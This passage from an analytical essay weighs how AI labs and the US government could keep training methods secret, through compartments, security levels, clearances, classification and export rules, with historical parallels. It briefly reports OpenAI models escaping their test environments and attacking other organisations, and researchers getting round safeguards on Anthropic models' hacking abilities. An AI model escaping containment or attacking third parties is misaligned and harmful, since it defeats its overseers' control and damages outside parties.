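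The two findings can both be true because Mertens and colleagues explain differences between conventional models up to March 2025, while Kaplan describes progress that includes reasoning models and continues through 2026. For recent models, Kaplan's account is the better guide. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a similar estimate, attributing perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress to algorithms.

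The division between algorithms and computing power is also less clean than either account suggests. Reinforcement learning uses computing power too, so some of the improvement from o1 to o3 came from doing more of it. Developers also need chips to discover better algorithms in the first place. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this formula for the pace of software progress:

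$$\text{progress}\propto L^{0.55}K^{0.45}$$

$L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $K$ is the computing power available for experiments. Doubling $K$ with the same staff speeds up progress by about 37%. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though a single training run can be fairly small. A company with more chips may lead mainly because it can test more ideas.

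This limits what a rival can gain from one leak. The rival benefits once from the leaked insight, while a leader with more computing power for research keeps finding new ones. To stay close, the rival needs either a steady supply of leaks and recruits or enough chips to make its own discoveries.

But if a frontier model takes fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, more companies can afford to use an insight once they have it. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter worries that this would undermine plans to publish algorithms while monitoring only the largest computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers "most" of its models, and that the strongest may have needed more. If Nesov is right, only a few well-funded rivals could match those models, even if every rival had the complete recipe.

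## Closing the channels inside a company

An AI developer in California has little control over how often its researchers change jobs or how soon a rival has the same idea, but it has more control over how many people know each secret and what they can take with them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a company would have to do to protect its algorithmic insights, from routine precautions to rules strict enough for an intelligence agency.

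### Why the experts worried most about people

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew their main evidence from a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten of the 20 experts came in person and ten contributed in their own time. On worksheets, the experts judged whether each way of taking an insight was feasible for each of five classes of attacker, and whether a company could counter it. The researchers combined these yes-or-no answers into scores from 1 to 5, compared how strong the attacks and defences seemed, and adjusted their draft security standards where the two didn't match. Eight experts also gave 45-minute interviews.

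The experts consistently named human sources as the highest-priority threat. This includes outsiders who recruit or pressure an employee, and employees who say too much without realizing it. Former employees were among the few risks that the experts thought all five classes of attacker could exploit. Most of the other risks in that group, such as badly configured systems, depended more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

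These ratings are opinions about what could happen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not publish the scores for individual risks, so readers can't tell how far ahead human sources were. They list eight of the experts under security engineering or security leadership, three under human intelligence, and only one each under AI research and AI safety. These experts were probably better at judging how a secret might escape than how much a precaution would slow a research team.

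### Five levels of security

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels, each meant to stop one class of attacker. Each level includes the measures of those below it. A company can choose a higher level for its model weights than for its insights, or protect some insights more than others. The researchers don't recommend a level, because the right one depends on what an insight is worth and who might want it.

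| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Main change for a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Signs a non-disclosure agreement that covers insights |
| 2 | A professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sees sensitive research only if their work requires it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Belongs to a formal compartment, and the company monitors what leaves it |
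| 4 | 100 specialists with a year and up to $10 million | Needs approval for foreign travel and publications, and can work only from approved places |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years and up to $1 billion | Has government clearance, works at an isolated site and may have to live there |

They illustrate the levels with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who works on training data. Another team at her company has found a recipe for training models with much less computing power. She wants to know how well it works with different kinds of data, so her team can decide which data to collect next.

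At a company with no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. Level 1 adds encryption, logging and better protection against outsiders, but any employee can still open the recipe. At level 2, Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the other team. The team head sends Chen a summary of how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data, which is all she needs. No software enforces this, so it works only if managers are disciplined about what they share.

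Level 2 also adds a formal exit procedure. When someone resigns, the company promptly cancels their access, collects its devices, asks them to confirm they have returned or deleted company data, and reminds them of their duty of confidentiality. People are then less likely to take files by accident, but someone determined to keep files may sign the confirmation anyway, as xAI alleges Xuechen Li did. The procedure also can't remove what people remember. It is a modest remedy, given that the experts thought even the weakest attacker could exploit this risk.

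Level 2 also includes whistleblower protection, which means staff must be able to report security concerns, including abuses by insiders, without fear of reprisal. The company benefits because a colleague may notice carelessness or theft that its software misses. The measure covers security problems rather than dangerous models, so it is narrower than the protection the open letter's signatories wanted.

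At level 3, each compartment has a codename, a list of authorised members and its own non-disclosure agreement. Chen still gets a summary, but now the company logs the transfer, and its monitoring system flags it as the first between the two compartments. The company also screens new recruits, inspects desks and devices at random, and uses software that learns each person's normal behaviour and reports anything unusual. Researchers can't use their own laptops for sensitive work or leave notes on their desks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think these measures are within the range of what defence contractors and other security-conscious companies already do.

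Level 4 extends to researchers' private lives. The company reviews their papers, blog posts and social media profiles, restricts their foreign travel, and requires those with the most sensitive knowledge to disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure. A security team combines records of building entry, travel and communications to look for warning signs. People in the most privileged roles must take holidays, partly so that whoever covers for them might notice something wrong. Chen's request now needs approval from two people in the other compartment, and her copy of the summary carries a marker that would identify it if it leaked.

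At level 5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who may not see its technical content. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it between buildings under a two-person rule. She can't work from home, and she can discuss the work only in approved rooms. The company may also require staff to live on or next to the site, which would limit their unsupervised contact with outsiders. Even so, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

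None of the measures on their list stops Chen from resigning and joining a rival. Level 5's cooling-off periods apply to researchers who move between compartments, not to those who leave the company. Compartments protect the recipe mainly by keeping her from learning it.

### How much longer a secret lasts if fewer people know it

The earlier formula for a secret's median life, $\ln 2/(Nmq+r)$, gives a rough idea of how much this helps. The table reduces $N$, the number of people who know the secret, from 50 to 5. It keeps the invented values of 0.15 for $m$, the yearly rate at which each person moves to a rival, and 0.2 for $q$, the chance that they then pass the secret on.

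| Rediscovery rate $r$ | People who know | Median life | Still secret after a year | Ended by a job move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a year | 50 | 3.3 months | 8% | 60% |
| 1 a year | 5 | 7.2 months | 32% | 13% |
| 0.2 a year | 50 | 4.9 months | 18% | 88% |
| 0.2 a year | 5 | about 24 months | 70% | 43% |

The smaller group adds about four months to the secret's median life if rivals are likely to find the idea themselves, and about 19 months if they aren't. When $r$ is 1, cutting the group again, from five people to two, would add less than three weeks, because the median could not exceed 8.3 months even if nobody ever left.

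Compartments are therefore most useful for ideas that rivals are unlikely to find themselves, such as a method that depends on a surprising experimental result. A company gains little by hiding an obvious next step that several competitors are about to try. But it has to guess which kind of idea it has, and people may overestimate how original their own work is.

It may also be impossible to limit an important method to five people. A small research team can keep an unfinished idea to itself, but once the company uses the idea to train its main model, engineers have to run the code and fix it when it fails. The company can still give each of them only part of the method. In the formula, 50 people who each have a 2% chance of passing on the secret are equivalent to five who each have a 20% chance, because the result depends only on the product $Nmq$.

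The five people who know the whole method may also be the people rivals most want to hire. If they leave twice as often as other staff, and rediscovery is slow, the secret's median life falls from about 24 months to 17.

Compartments are less effective at hiding that a method works. Chen's summary leaves out the recipe, but she learns from it that the company has found a much cheaper way to train models. If she repeats that to a friend at another company, that company has a reason to start looking for one too.

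### What secrecy costs

Compartments make it slower to get an answer from another team. Without them, Chen only has to send one message. At level 5 she has to wait for administrators, researchers, a security officer and couriers, and she has to know what to ask. A researcher who reads another team's work out of curiosity may notice a connection that nobody would have thought to ask about.

Suppose a company has 20 promising ideas, and that some of them work much better in pairs. There are 190 possible pairs. If the company divides the ideas equally among four compartments, only 40 of those pairs are inside a single compartment. More generally, with $n$ ideas divided equally among $k$ compartments, the share of pairs in which both ideas are in the same compartment is

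$$\frac{n/k-1}{n-1}$$

With 20 ideas and four compartments, this is 21%. A sensible company would group closely related ideas together, so it would lose fewer useful pairs than this figure suggests. It could also let a few senior people see everything, although level 5 forbids that for the most sensitive compartments. But those people could then take the most with them if they left, and senior people do sometimes leave, as Jeff Dean did from Google.

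A company might accept a considerable slowdown if its secrets lasted longer. The average number of secrets it holds at any time is its yearly rate of discovery multiplied by the average life of a secret, which in this model is $1/(Nmq+r)$ years. If $r$ is 1, a company that makes 20 discoveries a year would hold about eight secrets at a time when 50 people know each one, and about 17 when only five do. Compartments would have to cut its rate of discovery by 54% to bring the number back to eight.

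The real break-even point is probably lower, because a company that made discoveries at half its former speed would also take longer to find out what its rivals already knew, and it couldn't restrict every discovery to five people. Still, the example suggests that a slowdown of 10% or 20% could be worth accepting. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the losses in productivity but don't estimate their size, so it's hard to say whether a typical slowdown would be that small.

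Secrecy can also drive people away. Google DeepMind's hiring position worsened at about the time it tightened its publication rules, though this may have other causes. Wilkins reports growing frustration among its London staff over legal limits on what they may say. Level 4 would impose stricter limits on researchers who are used to conferences and published papers. Level 5 would restrict some insights to people cleared by a single country, which in an American company would exclude foreign researchers regardless of ability.

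Strict rules may even shorten a secret's life if they annoy everyone without reducing the number of people who know it. If $r$ is 1 and 50 people still know the secret, its median life falls from 3.3 months to 2.8 when the rate at which they move to rivals rises from 0.15 to 0.2 a year.

Companies also have to restrict their AI tools. An internal assistant that can read all of a company's code may reveal one compartment's work to a member of another without anyone intending it. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) describes the trade-off of keeping all code in one shared store, called a monorepo. This makes it easier to work across projects but doesn't isolate them, and coding agents often have broad access to the store. Giving each agent only its user's permissions would solve part of the problem but make the agent less useful for work that spans several projects.

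AI agents could also make secrecy easier. If they take over more of the engineering, fewer people will need to know a method for the company to use it. Level 4 forbids coding assistants that send sensitive work to an outside company. This should hinder a frontier developer little, because it can use its own models, but it would hinder a startup that relies on another company's assistant much more.

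Small companies would also struggle to pay for shielded rooms and separate sites. According to another RAND study, on how governments and industry could strengthen AI security, overly strict requirements could limit innovation and create barriers for small firms.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2, and about the importance of compartments and of managing insider risk. They disagreed about physical security. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded buildings were necessary or worth the money, but those from the intelligence community mostly thought such measures essential against foreign states.

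The experts argued most about measures that would damage productivity, collaboration and company culture. Those who wanted strong security generally accepted that it would be very expensive, and those who stressed the expense generally accepted that the threat was real. They disagreed about whether strong security was worth it for a particular company.

The value of individual insights suggests that the highest levels of security usually aren't worthwhile. An ordinary insight might increase a developer's effective compute by 6% to 9%, which hardly seems to justify years of construction and a workforce that can't travel freely. A rare breakthrough such as reasoning training would justify much stricter security, especially before rivals knew that it worked.

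The answer also depends on which rival the company worries about. Levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop foreign intelligence services. Another American developer can learn a great deal just by hiring the company's employees. The main defence against that is to let fewer people know each secret, which a company can do at levels 2 and 3. A company that only wants to stay ahead of domestic competitors would get most of the available benefit from those two levels.

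### What developers do now

OpenAI's practices are the best documented. It restricted who could discuss its first reasoning model as part of a system called "tenting", which keeps teams' code, data and even conversations separate, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced AI models* reported that the company also began scanning fingerprints, and kept internal systems offline unless someone had explicitly approved a connection. OpenAI had been preparing the changes for months, but stepped them up after DeepSeek released its reasoning model in January 2025, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

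A more recent Reuters story, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026), describes a less orderly company. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that it kept most of its code in a monorepo, and that anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Much of the company's research documentation was on GitHub and Slack. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled stores, and that the monorepo does not contain model weights or critical details about its models. It has also restricted access to sensitive research.

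Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI protected a few projects strictly and left the rest fairly open. Its security would then not fit any single level. Fingerprint scans for the most sensitive areas are a level 4 measure, while letting any engineer read code resembles what Chen's company does at level 1.

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, blamed competition, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Some employees who had taken their concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board got a similar impression.

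Protecting whistleblowers improves security only if managers act on their reports. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes two employees who warned executives by email that the company's precautions were inadequate. Executives told them that testing had to proceed as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environments and attacked other organisations.

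In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find company documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. If they are, the case supports the experts' emphasis on insiders and shows why a company should restrict what its AI tools can retrieve for each employee.

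By then OpenAI had begun to change its priorities. In August an executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. On 2 November the company announced a security sprint with outside researchers from Cathedral Systems, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) reported. In a statement on its partnerships with governments, OpenAI also says it will keep investing heavily in protection against insider threats.

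OpenAI has also become stricter with its staff. In autumn 2026 it parted ways with three researchers who, it said, had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to The News International's *OpenAI takes action against three researchers over sensitive information* (2026), which cited the Wall Street Journal.

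The reports don't establish what the information was, or whether it would have helped a competitor. But a company that strictly enforces confidentiality will punish disclosures to a safety group as well as to a rival. California's AI safety law probably wouldn't protect the employee, because such a group is not among the recipients it lists. A company depends more on its own managers to listen to warnings as it becomes harder for employees to consult outsiders.

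Less is public about other developers. The precautions that xAI described in its trade secret lawsuits are roughly level 2 and 3 measures. Google DeepMind's reviews and delays of research papers resemble part of level 4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 Substack essay, judges frontier companies' security to be broadly equivalent to level 3 on a different scale, which RAND developed earlier for model weights. The companies' protection of insights may well be weaker, because insights are harder to confine.

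Moving to level 4 or 5 would take a company years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise any developer that might need those levels to start planning its buildings, staff vetting and supply chains now. They also think a company would need the government's help to put some of the measures in place.

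## Closing the channels by law: clearances, classification and export rules

A government can protect a secret in ways no company can. It can check a recruit's history against intelligence files and imprison people who reveal what they learned, even decades after they changed jobs. The United States has five main legal tools for this, all older than today's AI industry.

| Tool | What triggers it | Does it reach privately funded AI research? | Would covering secret training methods need a new law? |
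|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | An official decides that disclosure would damage national security | Only if the government owns, produces or controls the information | Yes, unless the developer agrees |
| Security clearance | A job requires classified information | Only if the developer handles such information | Yes, to impose it on every frontier developer |
| "Restricted data" | The information concerns nuclear weapons or nuclear material | Yes, but only on nuclear subjects | Yes |
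| Invention secrecy order | Someone applies for a patent | Yes, but a developer need not apply | Yes |
| Export rules | Someone releases controlled technology to a foreign national | Yes | Perhaps not, though lawyers dispute how far the rules stretch |

### What officials can classify

American officials classify most secrets under Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in 2009. It lets them mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret if its disclosure could be expected to damage national security. But the order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. So it doesn't cover a training method that a company develops with its investors' money, even if the method would be useful to a foreign army.

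A developer can agree to classification in a contract, as defence companies do. The government can also classify what its staff learn about a company's model. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles code-breaking and electronic spying, to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) reports that developers may submit models up to 30 days before a wider release. An NSA tester would have to keep the results secret, but the developer could still describe its own tests to anyone.

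### Information that is secret from birth

Congress made nuclear weapons an exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about them is "restricted data" from the moment someone creates it, even if no official has classified it. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that this applies even to a student who works everything out alone. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work.

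Three years later the government sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, to stop it from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had used interviews and public material, but the government argued that nobody had put the article's ideas together in public before. A judge temporarily blocked publication. Other publications then printed similar information and the government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

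The act could affect AI developers whose models explain how to build a nuclear bomb. Zhang and Henderson think that published weights might be restricted data if anyone could extract bomb-making information from them. If a model stays on its developer's machines, only its answers might be restricted data. But a method for training models isn't nuclear information, even if a model trained with it is good at physics.

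An equivalent rule for AI research would need an act of Congress, and someone would probably challenge it in court. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the rule would be a prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it happens. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms, because people write them and discuss them with one another, though commercial research may get less protection than academic work. They don't expect it to protect weights, which are instructions for a machine. The Constitution would therefore make algorithmic insights harder to restrict than weights, and they are already harder to guard.

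They rely mainly on a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption software. A federal court agreed that the software was speech, but the case never produced a binding precedent.

The constitutional problem is much smaller for employees who agree to secrecy in return for access. In 1980 the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer, Frank Snepp, hand over his earnings from a book he published without the agency's review, although the government did not claim that the book revealed any secrets. But a researcher at another company who independently has the same idea as one of these employees has signed no such agreement. Only a rule like the one for nuclear weapons could stop that person from publishing it, and such a rule would not stop a researcher in Beijing.

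### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private research, but only through the patent system. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency objects to publication, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret for a year, and can renew the order indefinitely. Around 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s. Inventors who obey can claim compensation for the lost use of their inventions. Disobeying an order is punishable by up to two years in prison.

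In 1978 a patent secrecy order stopped George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, from discussing an encryption device he had invented. Officials withdrew the order after protests. An AI developer can avoid such orders by not applying for a patent, and it has little reason to patent a method it wants to hide, because patents are public.

### Getting a clearance

A security clearance is the government's decision, after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information. Nobody can apply for one on their own. A company sponsors the employees who need access, usually after getting its own clearance. Investigators look into each person's finances, criminal record, foreign contacts and drug use, and may interview neighbours and former colleagues.

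In early 2025 a Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average, even leaving out the slowest tenth of cases, though agencies can grant some people interim access sooner. In the earlier illustrative model, a secret that 50 people knew had a median life of three to five months, so many secrets would reach a rival before a new recruit could lawfully hear them.

Clearances are also normally for US citizens only. An agency can give a foreigner with rare skills limited access to particular information, but seldom does. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites a Center for Security and Emerging Technology finding that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The share who could not get a clearance is smaller, because some of them have become citizens and others are Americans who studied abroad. No frontier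 developer publishes its own figure, but excluding even a third of a company's researchers from its best methods would do more damage than most leaks.

Most companies can't choose on their own to hire only citizens. Federal law forbids them to reject refugees or recent permanent residents for not being citizens, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship.

Vetting without a clearance would be less drastic. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells defence and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to protect AI technology, which could include help with vetting staff. Just Security proposes basing the checks on what each job gives access to. Most employees would need only basic screening. Those who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would answer questions about foreign travel,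 business and contacts. The few who could copy the model weights would face checks modelled on those for a clearance.

Government help would also solve a legal problem in California, where an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background must tell the person what the investigation covers and let them ask for a copy of the report. A company looking for links to a foreign intelligence service may not want to share its findings with the suspect. Under Just Security's proposal, the government could keep the sensitive details and give the company only a recommendation.

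### What a clearance would change about job moves

A cleared researcher could still resign and join a competitor the next day, but would risk up to ten years in prison under the Espionage Act for revealing classified information. The agreement people sign when they get a clearance binds them for life. Even if the new employer has a clearance too, its staff aren't entitled to hear the secret unless their work requires it.

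Researchers could discuss a classified method only in approved rooms and put it only on approved computers, which would make it hard to use by accident. Someone who wrote it into a rival's ordinary code would expose every colleague who opened the file to an investigation. A sensible company would avoid that risk, whereas under trade secret law it can often benefit from what recruits remember without anyone noticing.

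In the formula for a secret's median life, clearances would mainly reduce $q$, the chance that someone who moves to a rival passes the secret on. Suppose 50 people know the secret, the yearly rate of moves to rivals stays at 0.15, and the threat of prison cuts $q$ from 0.2 to 0.05.

| Rediscovery rate $r$ | Median life without clearances | Median life with clearances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 a year | 3.3 months | 6.0 months |
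| 0.2 a year | 4.9 months | 14.5 months |

The drop in $q$ is a guess. Clearances don't make a remembered idea any easier to trace, and the government, like a company, can punish only the disclosures it discovers. A trial may also force prosecutors to confirm or reveal more secrets, and Mark and Scher note that agencies often handle leaks through internal sanctions for this reason. Even a serious case can take decades to surface. In the early 1980s, Ben-Ami Kadish, an American engineer, gave an Israeli agent documents that included restricted data on nuclear weapons, and he wasn't arrested until 2008.

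Classification also conflicts with selling a product. If a company trained its main model with a classified method, the engineers who ran the training would need clearances, and so would the data centre. The government would also have to decide whether the finished model reveals enough about the method to be classified itself. A company could manage this for a model used only internally, but it would be very awkward for one with millions of customers.

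### When talking to a colleague counts as an export

Under the Commerce Department's export rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California has exported it to that person's home country, even if the technology never leaves the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents, so export law allows a Chinese engineer with a green card to see information that the clearance system would keep from them.

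Other foreign employees may need a licence. Just Security explains that each application covers one person and includes their résumé, and the company must keep that employee away from the controlled work until it gets an answer. Citizens of partner countries are exempt for some technology, but Chinese nationals are not. The State Department's policy is to refuse licences that would give Chinese nationals access to military technology. A developer that tests whether its model can help design a weapon might have to exclude its Chinese staff from the tests, since the model's answers could be controlled.

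Chipmakers and aerospace companies have worked under these rules for decades. They set out in a written plan who may see which technology, and they log access to sensitive files. Just Security points out that AI developers would have to log conversations with the model too, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in any file.

No general export rule covers methods of training language models. The Commerce Department could add one more easily than Congress could pass a classification law, but it would leave large gaps. Export rules generally exclude published information, so a company could post a method on its website even if it couldn't explain that method privately to a Chinese employee. More importantly, export rules can slow the spread of knowledge to other countries, but they don't protect a developer from its domestic competitors, because an American who moves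 from one American developer to another and explains everything hasn't exported anything.

The department tested the limits of its powers on 12 June 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), it told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", access to its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models. Researchers had reportedly found a way round the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for all of them, and its own foreign employees lost access too.

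The department had sent an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export needs a licence. It regularly sends such letters to companies that sell chip technology to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the order was legally doubtful. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't have it. A customer with employees in Canada also sued to overturn the order.

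The department backed down before any court had settled these questions. On 26 June it exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. In November the department's export bureau, BIS (2026), released a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which doesn't restrict know-how either.

For 18 days or less, foreign researchers at Anthropic could not use models that some of them had presumably helped to build, but those who had helped still knew how they had done it. According to Just Security, officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of American developers from frontier models in general, but dropped the idea after companies objected. Such a ban would not have removed what employees already knew either, and it would have given some of the people with the most valuable knowledge a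 reason to leave the country.

### China's travel limits

At the end of February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials worried that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the US might detain them to gain leverage in negotiations. There was no outright ban, but people who went had to report their plans beforehand and, on their return, tell the authorities what they had done and whom they had met.

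In March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that the company's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding their passports.

These limits make it harder for a foreign company to recruit a researcher or draw one into conversation at a conference. They don't stop researchers from changing jobs within China. Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's models, joined the electronics company Xiaomi later in 2025. The limits also didn't keep DeepSeek's methods secret, since the company had published its reasoning method that January and went on publishing papers and model weights. They may have protected its unfinished work, but there is no public evidence either way.

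The US government could not easily copy this policy. It can require cleared staff to report foreign travel and may revoke the clearance of anyone who doesn't, but confiscating private researchers' passports would be much harder to defend in court.

### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, combined nearly every secrecy measure that people now propose for AI. Its staff needed clearances, most knew only their own part of the work, and many lived behind a fence. Two physicists at its Los Alamos laboratory still gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, neither knowing that the other was spying.

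Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee, arrived with the British team in 1944. He had been a communist, but the Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was safe. Theodore Hall, an American, joined the laboratory at 18 and approached the Soviets himself. Neither spied mainly for money. Fuchs confessed in 1950 and went to prison. Prosecutors never charged Hall, partly because the best evidence came from decoded Soviet messages that the government wanted to keep secret.

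Their colleagues had unusual freedom to talk. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, had insisted that its scientists discuss one another's problems because he thought they would otherwise take too long to build the bomb. The case is therefore a better test of clearances than of strict compartments, though it also shows why a laboratory might reject such compartments even in wartime.

The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the plutonium bomb in August 1949. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress estimated that spies had saved it at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information, which implies a saving of two or three years. Another historian, Alex Wellerstein, has stressed that the Soviets were short of uranium and had to build huge factories, which spies could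 not do for them. On that view, the saving may have been smaller.

Chips limit what an AI developer can do with a stolen method, much as factories limited the Soviets. But the Soviets started with almost none of the factories they needed, while a leading AI company already has its data centres, so it could use a stolen method far sooner.

An earlier secret from the same field lasted well. In 1940, before the government took control, American physicists agreed to withhold some of their results. Mark and Scher describe one such result, a measurement showing that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a chain reaction can keep going. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. The Americans had kept a single number from a rival that was unlikely to correct its mistake.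 An AI developer would have similar luck if its competitors had tried its best method, made an error and given up.

### Public-key cryptography

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, is nearly the opposite case. None of its staff revealed its secret, public-key cryptography, but the agency lost its advantage anyway. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography, which now protects much of the internet, removed that need. Each person can publish one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and keep private a second key that decrypts it.

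| Idea | At GCHQ | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting without a shared secret key is possible | James Ellis, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 |
| A practical method based on multiplying large primes | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 |
| A way for two strangers to agree on a key | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |

GCHQ did not acknowledge its work until December 1997, when the academics' version was already the basis of a large industry. The agency had kept the history secret for 27 years, but academics had arrived at the same ideas within two to six years.

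No rival company was trying to hire Cocks, and he could not have told one about his work, so rediscovery is the only term left in the formula. At a rediscovery rate of 0.2 a year, the median life of such a secret is about three and a half years, which is close to how long his lasted. Far more people now work on frontier AI than worked on public cryptography in the early 1970s, and they have AI systems to help them, so a similar secret would probably not last as long today.

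### A cleared insider in 2023

Modern clearance systems have the same weakness as the one at Los Alamos. Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had a Top Secret clearance because he maintained networks that carried intelligence, though he had no need to read it. He posted hundreds of pages of it, including documents on the war in Ukraine, to a chat group of online friends. Supervisors had noticed him looking at material unrelated to his job and warned him, but he kept his access for months. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2024.

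The investigators who checked Teixeira's background looked mostly for debts, crimes and foreign ties, but he seems to have leaked secrets mainly to impress his friends. AI developers have technicians in similar jobs, and should limit what each of them can access. A company can do this without the government.

### The NSA's proposals for AI cryptography

In late 2026 the American government came close to treating one area of private AI research as classified work. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because it feared China might steal the work.

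Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, relays a Reuters report that all three companies paused, Anthropic in October and Google in November. VandeHei was less sure that all of them had. The NSA was also considering rules that would require clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography, limit customers' use of commercial models to look for flaws in encryption, and let the agency see any important finding first. It had shared the proposals with the companies, but Reuters could not establish whether they would become formal rules or who would enforce them.

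The NSA responded on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and was helping companies defend themselves against foreign spies, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against foreign spies* (2026). The agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026).

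The companies could accept such rules voluntarily, since they depend on the government's goodwill. VandeHei reports that the administration has already rejected or pulled back several unreleased models with little public notice. If a company refused, the government would face the legal limits on classifying private research, and a mathematician who wanted to publish would have a strong free-speech argument.

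Clearances could stop a researcher from taking a code-breaking method to another company, but they might not keep it secret for long. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. If two companies found such weaknesses at about the same time, a third, possibly outside America, could well do so too.

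Keeping the methods secret for a short time could still help a lot, because it would give banks and hospitals more time to switch to newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. The two companies said the weaknesses don't affect those standards, and the NSA has urged organisations to adopt them. This is a much better reason for temporary secrecy about a particular attack than for permanent secrecy about how to train AI models.

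### Reporting danger in classified work

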